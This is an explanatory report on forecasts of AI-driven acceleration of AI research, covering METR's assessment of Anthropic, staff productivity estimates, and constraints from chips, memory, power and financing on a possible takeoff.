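In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the superhuman AI researcher was 2031. By August 2026 it was the end of 2028, and on 10 November *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) brought it forward again. The forecasters all now expect the superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming companies don't deliberately slow down much. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

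Their main reason was METR's estimate, five days earlier, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues estimate from this that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

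They projected the speed-up forward in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027. An exponential trend in how much faster staff say AI makes them work gives mid-2028, and a trend in the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027. Among runs of their December model that reached a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026, the median date was February 2027. Also requiring the runs to match a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May gives a later date, because this excludes runs with steeper growth.

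The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks because several of them depend on the same measurement at one company. METR also would not have been surprised by a true pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. The revision was also very large for a model that had been updated in August. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong with the model but reached no firm conclusion.

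Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed in *Quickly, There's No Time* that forecasts should move earlier, but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues mainly that faster AI research is evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but doesn't show that the resulting AI will be superhuman at everything else. Other kinds of work may need data that a company can't generate on its own computers. Cunningham and colleagues' equations also allow AI to get rapidly better at improving algorithms while its broader abilities and the economy don't accelerate.

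### Sceptics of the loop

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction author, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he argues that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, and stronger still to run away.

Cunningham and colleagues also think the loop is currently too weak to sustain itself, but by much less. They measure AI's ability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On their figures, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The loop sustains itself if those points double research productivity, a gain of about 15% a point. Using AI companies' reports of how much AI helps their engineers, they put the actual gain at around 9% a point since coding agents appeared, and rising. By that estimate, doubling the loop's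 strength would be more than enough for it to sustain itself. They call their calculation rough, and the self-reported gains it relies on tend to be too high.

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics blogger Noah Smith summarizes another of Naam's arguments, that each improvement in AI takes more research and money than the last. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion from their own model, in which ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. But r already accounts for this effect, which stops the loop only if ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows.

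Naam also argued that progress wasn't yet accelerating. METR's report appeared six weeks later and is the most direct reply, though Anthropic withheld much of the data behind it.

A stronger point is that AI does only short pieces of real research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's records of its own staff's AI use to test forecasts. The length of task that AI could finish with 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or extensions of METR's trend had predicted. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, when real work is messier. This counts against forecasts that treat benchmark scores as a guide to research ability, including stage 1 of the AI Futures model in its original form. It is weaker evidence against the loop itself, because a company could automate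 many short tasks and still speed up.

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Patel thinks both fields reward enormous persistence in trying fairly simple ideas. The comparison works best for the parts of AI research that are quick to check, such as making a program run faster. A computer can check a proof in hours, but a new model design may need a large training run to show whether it is better.

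David Thorstad argues more generally, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), that philosophers who predict runaway self-improvement rely on growth assumptions they haven't adequately supported. Researchers have tried to provide that support by estimating r, but their estimates so far haven't settled the question.

### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI, argued in a personal capacity in November 2026 that participants in the debate conflate weak and strong recursion. Weak recursion means that a technology is an important input to making better versions of itself, as when railways carried the rails for new railways or programmers use software to write software. Strong recursion means that a technology plans and builds its successor on its own, which has never happened.

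Ball sees plenty of evidence that AI companies are in weak recursion and almost none that they are in strong recursion. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and Ball suspects that people usually do the specifying, in line with goals that managers set. Weak recursion could still make AI progress faster than ever over the next year or so, so Ball supports outside evaluators and safety audits. Ball would not ban the use of AI in AI research, partly because safety research depends on it too, but wants laws against handing control of AI development to AI.

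Whether people still take part in AI research helps show who is in control, but it's a poor guide to speed. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, progress accelerates when the feedback is strong enough, whether or not people still take part. Without strong feedback, the acceleration would fade even under full automation. People could also become the bottleneck long before companies remove them from the process, which would give a company racing its rivals a reason to automate the rest of their work.

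## How much AI already speeds up AI research

METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. This finding, which prompted the November forecasts, is also the best evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research. It comes from the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published on 5 November after examining the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October.

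### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of efficiency gains in training, training compute figures, headcounts, spending on AI agents, code volumes and staff surveys. It also interviewed about 15 key employees. In a few cases Anthropic held back information it considered too sensitive. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces the list of evidence and much of METR's summary.

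METR's main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's range for the true pace is wider, at 1.3 to 3 times the old rate.

Part of the evidence comes from three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October but had not released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with an earlier model, Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models. Mowshowitz points out that the released models alone could still be read as showing a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace.

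Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods and other sets of benchmarks and models, and nearly every version gave a figure of about two. The strongest objection Rodriguez found was Toby Ord's, that Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, Ord gets a pace only 1.4 times the old one. Todd (2026) had already considered, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, whether the Mythos jump came from a one-off rise in training compute or from Anthropic catching up with its rivals.

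METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, says METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the benchmark trend was the part Anthropic let it publish. Rodriguez also reports that Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when measured against other companies' models. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or may have tuned its models to the tests less than its rivals had. Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced.

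Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

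METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together, according to uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report's opening. Because of the redactions, outsiders can argue about the 1.9 but have to take METR's word for most of the evidence behind the rest.

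### The share that AI accounts for

METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, though it is very uncertain about the number. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR doubts they could have sustained it for a year. The timing also fits, because the trend steepened in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code alone for hours. One researcher told METR that the company was finding promising directions because people can try ten ideas on Claude and "just see what sticks". METR still thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, so AI's share must have grown since.

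If an acceleration multiplies the overall pace by M and AI accounts for a share s of it, then AI alone multiplies the pace by M^s, assuming the causes multiply one another. METR's central figures give 1.9^0.8, or about 1.7, the same as the estimate that Lifland and colleagues used in their November forecast.

| Overall pace, compared with the past | AI's effect if its share is 80% | AI's effect if its share is 50% |
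|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.23 | 1.14 |
| 1.4 | 1.31 | 1.18 |
| 1.9 | 1.67 | 1.38 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 1.73 |

The disagreement about the overall pace matters more here than the disagreement about the share. All of these figures also exclude any help AI gave before October 2025, because the baseline already includes it.

Tadepalli has argued that growth in R&D compute brings AI's share below half. Greenblatt's formula can test this. For AI's share to fall to half, something else has to multiply the pace by 1.38. The formula raises compute to the power 0.45, and 2^0.45 is about 1.37, so if compute did that alone, Anthropic must have had about twice as much R&D compute over the year as its earlier trend would have given it. Only growth above that trend counts, because compute was already growing during the baseline period.

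So the claim is possible, but only if R&D compute broke sharply from its trend at about the time coding agents improved. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, since companies do most of their experiments outside the final training runs. Methods also differ in how they count a chip that runs Claude as a research assistant. One counts it as compute and another as AI labour, so two people with the same data could give AI quite different shares.

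METR also looked for bottlenecks and saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This bears directly on the dispute about whether scarce chips would stop the software feedback loop, but it is weak evidence. METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information, it says it isn't confident in the result, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

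### What the benchmarks cannot show

METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a stated goal and a gradable answer. Anthropic's index consists of such tasks. Research also involves choosing a problem and deciding whether to believe a surprising result, and nobody has a good way to measure either. METR says its estimate may be too high, partly because the index focuses on checkable tasks. METR also thinks Anthropic's progress in the baseline years may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look faster.

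Passing an automatic test also doesn't always mean that code is good enough to use. In work listed among METR's *Notes*, researchers found that software project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that pass a benchmark's tests.

Benchmarks can also understate progress. According to Rodriguez, AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks have not started rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve Millennium Prize problems. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) doubt that capability benchmarks reflect real automation and propose tracking other measures, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of staff. That share should rise if AI is replacing research labour.

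Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether AI progress had sped up across companies. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted later data left out of the fit, mainly up to six months ahead. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the Capabilities Index, METR's task lengths and a combined mathematics index. The best fit used two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

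The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and companies have not trained for those conditions. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect.

This acceleration began in 2024, well before the one that METR measured. Epoch AI links it to new training methods and more computation per answer, neither of which requires AI to do research. Reasoning models arrived during METR's baseline period, so Epoch AI's result gives little direct support to METR's. But it shows that progress can speed up considerably for reasons other than AI labour, which is a reason for caution about the 80% figure.

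### Staff estimates and controlled trials

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR measured for the company. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as with no AI, on projects they would have done anyway. By October, staff in informal Slack polls reported figures of around 12 times for the best internal model, double those reported for Mythos 5 a few months before.

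According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treats the October polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in May, citing its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

Greenblatt's formula gives a rough check on these numbers. With compute held fixed, researchers who were 12 times as productive would make progress 3.9 times as fast, above METR's whole range, and researchers who were four times as productive would make progress 2.1 times as fast. The central estimate of AI's effect, 1.67, requires only a 2.5-fold gain in labour. If scarce compute holds researchers back more than the formula assumes, individual researchers could still become much more productive while the company gains little.

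Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a literal fourfold gain would require AI to be as useful as having every employee work four hours in each hour, including in meetings. It thought this very unlikely and guessed, with low confidence, that the gain was about 1.55 times overall and 1.75 times for research engineering.

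Thomas Kwa of METR started from code volume instead. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Assuming each line is as good and as concise as before, Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone at least doubled a researcher's output under every standard economic model he tried. In the production function with an elasticity of 1, for example, an eightfold increase in an input with a weight of one-third doubles output. Some of Kwa's colleagues dispute the assumptions, and the result depends heavily on the one about the quality of each line.

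Randomised trials have found far smaller gains. In early 2025 METR had 16 experienced open-source developers complete 246 tasks in projects they knew well, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Afterwards they believed AI had made them about 20% faster, which is evidence that people overestimate these gains.

That result is out of date because the tools are now much better. METR repeated the trial with later tools and reported the new data in its *February 2026 progress report*. Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, though neither result ruled out zero effect. The true gains were probably larger, because many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial missed some of the work where AI helps most.

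The trials and the polls gave different results partly because they covered different people and tools. The trials covered developers using the AI tools on sale at the time to work on mature code they knew well. The polls asked Anthropic's staff about unreleased models, which they can run in large numbers at once. A trial measures the time taken on one task, but someone running ten agents in parallel may complete many more tasks without finishing any one of them much sooner. Some of those extra tasks are worth less than the ones people would have chosen to do themselves. Self-reports also overstate the speedup, though the first trial can't show how large the overstatement is at Anthropic in late 2026. A fair test there would require some researchers to give up AI for part of their work, and few would probably agree to that, given the speedups they report in Anthropic's polls.

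### What Anthropic reports about itself

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before it launched its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. In an October securities filing, Anthropic put the share for September above 90%, and daily code per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level. The second-quarter figure had been eight times the 2024 level. Model improvement did not speed up comparably between those quarters, so the volume of code is a poor measure of research progress. Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

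With each new model, Anthropic asks Claude to make a small training program run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so real training runs are unlikely to speed up by as much.

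Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents an open research question, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor alone, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

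Claude's judgement about what to do next is harder to assess. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, and had Claude propose a next step after seeing only the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated the model's step better than the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In 127 other moments, where the researcher had already made a strong choice, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

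Anthropic estimated from its own models' ratings that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work under human supervision by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. AI was substantially involved in more than 90% of the work, but the company had recorded no case of AI developing a new model entirely on its own. The 26% share helps explain why METR's staff heard mostly about AI assistance and expect autonomous contributions to matter more soon.

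As Claude wrote more code, human review became a bottleneck, so Anthropic now has an automated reviewer read each proposed change first. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the Claude website. Human engineers had missed all of those bugs. If AI wrote and reviewed all the code, the pace would depend on how many uncaught errors the company was willing to accept. Anthropic reports a similar shortage of attention outside engineering, where staff now produce more ideas and new tools than the company can pursue.

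These measurements also matter for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at AI that allows two years of progress in one. In its August risk report, the company said that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). It had lowered its confidence in this because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from Anthropic's private numbers. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed the threshold. McCandlish had promised a report with the company's own analysis of the pace and of where it stands against the policy.

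### Evidence from other companies

Each OpenAI researcher directs AI agents that do the equivalent of almost six eight-hour workdays every day, up from about half a workday at the start of 2026. In September, the agents would have cost about twice the researchers' pay (excluding stock) at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. According to Inc. Russia (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, gave these figures in a letter to the prime minister on 30 November. The figures don't show how much sooner OpenAI's next model will arrive, because the company could be using the extra work for experiments that it would previously have judged not worth running.

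The institute warned that automated research could speed up AI progress considerably as early as 2027, but called this a conjecture. It said that shortages of computing power and training data could limit the speedup, as could AI's inability to interpret ambiguous results by itself. Interpreting such results is the kind of open-ended work that METR's benchmarks leave out.

Many of the institute's statistics are the companies' own estimates, and the evidence on other companies is less detailed than METR's on Anthropic. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found that several leading laboratories say AI writes most of their new code. None of these laboratories reports systematically on how much of its research it has automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how many of its improvements came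 from AI's ideas.

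## Getting more computing power

A shortage of computing power is one of the main things that could slow automated AI research, so the speed of a takeoff depends partly on how quickly companies can get more of it. They can reassign existing chips in days, but a new chip factory takes years and a new power line can take a decade.

The usual unit of AI computing power is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one H100, a chip that Nvidia released in 2022. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million, after growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Growth in new capacity has slowed. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023. Its *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that growth since 2024 had been about 2.5-fold a year, a doubling every nine months.

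Better chips account for the smaller part of this growth. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, computing power per dollar grows 32% a year, doubling about every two and a half years. To get 2.5-fold annual growth, buyers also have to almost double their spending each year.

### Chips that already exist

The quickest way for an AI company to get more research compute is to reassign chips that serve its customers. These chips are already running in data centres and can also run research, so this should take days or weeks. Companies already ration customers' use. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes limits on heavy users and services that default to smaller models. Reassigning chips costs the company revenue, and the number of chips serving customers limits how much research compute it can gain this way.

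Renting a small number of extra chips is quick. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the wait at about zero for anything under $30 million, and Google Cloud takes some reservations a few hours to three days ahead. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year. Installation used to add months but has become faster. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that large cloud companies got Nvidia's newest systems, Rubin, working in about a month, half the time the previous generation took.

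A company can also rent huge numbers of chips if another company is willing to give them up. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay its rival xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a Tennessee data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor. Such deals don't add to the world's supply of chips, and they have become expensive. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that customers renewing long rentals of older Nvidia chips have agreed to pay up to twice the original rate.

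Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Their compute has grown faster than the rest of the industry's because they have taken a larger share. If they started with 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's supply tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that they could grow only as fast as the world's supply.

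### Data centres

A new data centre usually takes one to two years to build. The largest sites that Epoch AI tracks with satellite images and permits take between 1 and 3.6 years to reach one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, according to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Fitting out a building takes a large part of that time. Epoch AI assumes 150 days between the finished roof and the first working computers, unless the cooling or power equipment arrives late.

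How quickly a data centre gets built depends a lot on how much its owner prioritises speed. xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days, while a project of that size typically takes about two years. Companies are also building larger sites, and Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But a data centre is only useful with enough chips and the electricity to run them.

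### Chips, memory and packaging

Companies such as Nvidia, Google and Amazon design AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them. It prints the circuits on silicon wafers using extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply most of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the chips. TSMC then joins the memory to the processor, a step called advanced packaging.

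AI chips take months to make. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the processors about 16 weeks before the finished chips ship, and packages them about 8 weeks before. It also estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of the world's most advanced processor wafers. If phone and computer makers gave up all their advanced wafers, AI companies could have about eight times as many processors, but they wouldn't have enough memory or packaging to use them.

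TSMC's packaging capacity rose from about 14,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later, but still fell short of demand. I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that the shortage will ease slightly by 2027, when TSMC plans to have over 60% more capacity.

Memory is probably the tightest constraint on computing power in 2026. In late 2025, Epoch AI thought it might be, and Nvidia's purchases since then support that view. The company's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to October 2026, mainly because of multiyear memory contracts. This evidence is indirect, since a company might sign long contracts for other reasons. Rob Thubron's *TSMC CEO says it will be "a long time"* reports that equipment suppliers, wafers, packaging and power are also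 under strain.

Expanding an existing chip factory takes about two years, because ASML's machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive and engineers then have to install and tune them. A new factory takes four to five years. TSMC has nearly 20 projects under way, including new factories due to start production in Taiwan and Arizona between early 2027 and mid-2028, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). If AGI arrived in 2027, the chips made in the following year or two would come largely from factories that people had planned without its help.

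### Electricity

Power plants and grid connections often take longer to build than the data centres that need them. *The Rise of AI*, from NCEA, an American energy think tank critical of the shift away from fossil fuels, forecasts that gas turbines and engines will supply most new AI power over the next two to five years. It forecasts that new nuclear plants and long-distance power lines will take five to ten years. Even gas power may be delayed, as *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* reports a turbine backlog lasting into the early 2030s. It also says that a typical solar, wind or battery project takes about five years, including permits and grid studies.

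The utility AEP Ohio had to pause new data centre connections, partly because power infrastructure was slow to build. NCEA estimates that AI will need 75 to 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity in the United States by 2030.

Even that much new capacity would fall well short of what AI would need if computing power kept growing at its current rate. Stanford HAI puts the power capacity of AI data centres worldwide at 29.6 gigawatts in 2025. Leading chips do about 40% more computing per unit of electricity each year, so if total computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, the power it needs would still grow about 1.8-fold a year. AI data centres would then need more than 500 gigawatts by the end of 2030. If the United States added 100 gigawatts for AI and the rest of the world added as much again, the total would be about 230 gigawatts. Unless the world builds power for AI much faster than that,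 growth in computing power will slow down.

### What AGI would shorten

AGI could do the design, planning and paperwork for each of these steps much faster, but it would have less effect on physical work and on waiting.

| Way to get more compute | Time now | What AGI could shorten | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move chips from customers to research | Days to weeks | Adapting the software | Very little |
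| Rent or buy existing chips | Days to six months | Negotiation and setup | Delivery and installation |
| Build a data centre | Four months to 3.6 years | Design, scheduling, permit applications | Construction, power equipment, grid connection |
| Expand existing plants | About two years | Planning, tuning the production line | Delivery of new machines |
| Build a chip factory | Four to five years | Design, environmental studies | About three years of construction |
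| Add power plants and lines | Two to ten years | Grid studies, applications | Turbine queues, permits, construction |

Amdahl's law limits how much AGI could speed up building a chip factory. If AGI eliminated all the time except the three years of construction, a factory that now takes four and a half years would take three, a speedup of only 1.5 times. Concrete needs about four weeks to reach its design strength, and a wafer has to go through its processing steps in order. Regulators might also take as long as before to approve an application that AI wrote in an hour.

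AI could find ways to get more good chips out of existing factories, which would avoid the wait for new ones. Robots could also shorten construction, though Epoch AI considers this possible but very speculative. TSMC's plans for its American factories have already run into delayed environmental permits and a shortage of workers. AGI without robots would help with the permit applications but wouldn't supply the workers.

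### How AI revenue pays for compute

Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more compute, which makes better AI. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has been growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

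AI companies can also get chips and buildings before they have earned the money for them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. For the chips, investors committed to lend $34.5 billion to a separate company, which buys the computers, leases them to Anthropic for five years and uses the lease payments to repay the loans. Broadcom, which profits from the chips, promised to cover most of the losses if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of the debt with this protection, but wanted 8.5% on the riskiest part without it. The other $15.2 billion is for five data centres, and Google covers some of the risk.

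Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. The longer-term limit is the size of the economy. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Once the leading companies can no longer take chips from others, quadrupling their compute every year would require the industry to more than double its spending annually. Spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to over $8 trillion in 2030, which would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. Revenue growth could also slow earlier. You and Bye note that the two companies' combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 but took around four months to double again, though the dates and figures are too uncertain to show a clear slowdown.

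### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three ways in which AI could help to produce more AI. In the software loop, the main delay is the roughly three months needed to train a new leading model. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so that existing factories make better chips. Factories can start making a new design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that it would take about a year to make as much computing power as already exists. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more chip factories and supply them with everything from raw materials to machines, and each new factory takes years to build.

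They expect AI to automate software research first, because AI companies can observe their own staff at work, generate their own training data, and test the results on a computer. Chip research is also mostly mental work but covers a wider range of tasks. Much of the knowledge belongs to specialists at other companies who pass it on to apprentices, and checking an idea often requires a physical experiment. Chip production comes last because it also needs robots that can do a huge variety of physical jobs, and robotics has improved relatively slowly.

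The feedback loops that start later are more likely to keep accelerating once they start. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that full automation would lead to accelerating progress at about 50% for software alone, 65% for chip technology alone, 80% for chip production alone and 90% for all three together. In the past, doubling the inputs to hardware research led to roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. Twice as many robots can build twice as many factories if there are enough raw materials, and any improvement in the robots makes the growth faster. The estimates are rough and leave out regulation and conflict, which would probably affect factories more than software.

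These differences make several kinds of takeoff possible. If the software loop is too weak to accelerate, AI progress could continue at about the pace of 2020–2024 until robots are building chip factories, and then speed up over years. If the software loop is strong but runs out of improvements after about a thousandfold gain, progress could surge, slow down, and then speed up again when the factories catch up. A larger software gain might produce AI capable enough to shorten the delays in chipmaking before progress slowed. A surge driven by software alone would favour whoever already owned the most chips and the best algorithms, most likely in the United States. Growth that depended on factories would give more power to the countries that supply machines, materials and energy.

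### One doubling now, the next in years

Suppose an AI company has 2 million H100-equivalents, half for research and half for customers, when its AI becomes able to do all AI research. It moves the customers' chips to research and doubles its research compute to 2 million within weeks. The next doubling requires 2 million more. If other buyers have already booked everything that existing plants can make, the company has to pay for a new factory. Even if AGI finishes the design and permits immediately, construction takes three years, making the first chips takes about 16 weeks, and installing them takes a month, so the second doubling takes about 3.4 years.

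In Greenblatt's formula for AI research, doubling compute makes progress 37% faster. The company gets that gain almost at once, then waits more than three years for the next. If the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month and r is 0.7, so that each doubling takes longer than the last, software would become about 500 times more efficient during the wait. That calculation leaves out the company's shortage of chips for experiments.

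A real company would probably get more chips sooner, because existing plants are expanding. If it kept its share of the world's supply and current growth continued, its total compute would double in about nine months. But a company that had stopped serving customers would have lost the revenue that paid for its share, and would have no chips left to move from serving customers.

### Whether chips would hold back everything else

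Forecasters disagree about whether chip supply would limit only AI research or the whole economy after AGI. A rough calculation shows why chip supply could matter. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports that the total grew 2.6-fold over the past year, and another year at that rate would bring it to about 50 million. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, which matches a mid-range estimate for the human brain, and it can work 4.4 times as many hours as a full-time employee. If AI used computing power as efficiently as the brain, 50 million of these chips could do the work of about 220 million people. Matching the world's 3.6 billion workers would take about 16 times as many chips, or three more years of growth at the current rate. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, so the number of chips needed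 could be far higher or lower.

Computing power could be a bottleneck because its supply chain is long and specialised. Epoch AI estimates that a tenfold increase in a company's spending on compute adds about a year to the time between planning and use, because larger projects need new buildings, then new power plants, then new factories. It calculated that this would delay a trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

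Chip factories are cheap compared with what AI could earn. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* points out that Nvidia's 2025 earnings could have covered TSMC's capital spending for the previous three years. Long construction times delay growth but don't limit its size. Twenty factories started together take about as long as one, if suppliers can equip them all. If output rose tenfold after a four-year wait, growth would still average 78% a year. Robots could use simpler chips from older factories for some jobs, and better software could get more work out of existing chips. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), there is a good chance that scarce compute wouldn't stop such software improvements.

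The disagreement depends mainly on how much extra money can speed up construction, and Epoch AI acknowledges that there is little evidence on this. Colossus 1 is the best example of a project finished much faster than usual, but a data centre is far simpler than a chip factory. To equip twenty factories at once, ASML and its suppliers would have to expand first. Chips would therefore probably be scarce for the first few years after AGI, when almost every industry would want them. Chip supply would hold growth back much less once the factories started in those years were running. How soon that happened would depend on how quickly robots could take over construction and machine-making.

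## Factories and robots that build more factories and robots

Robots that could build chip factories could also build steelworks, power stations and more robots. This would remove the main limit on output today, which is labour. Extra factories are of little use without more workers to run them, and workers can't be manufactured. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, points out that people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest only replaces worn-out equipment.

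If robots and AI did all the work, factories could make their own workforce and so reinvest much more of their output. Production would then compound without new inventions, as in Trammell and Korinek's simplest model. This rapid growth, in which automated factories build more automated factories, is called an industrial explosion.

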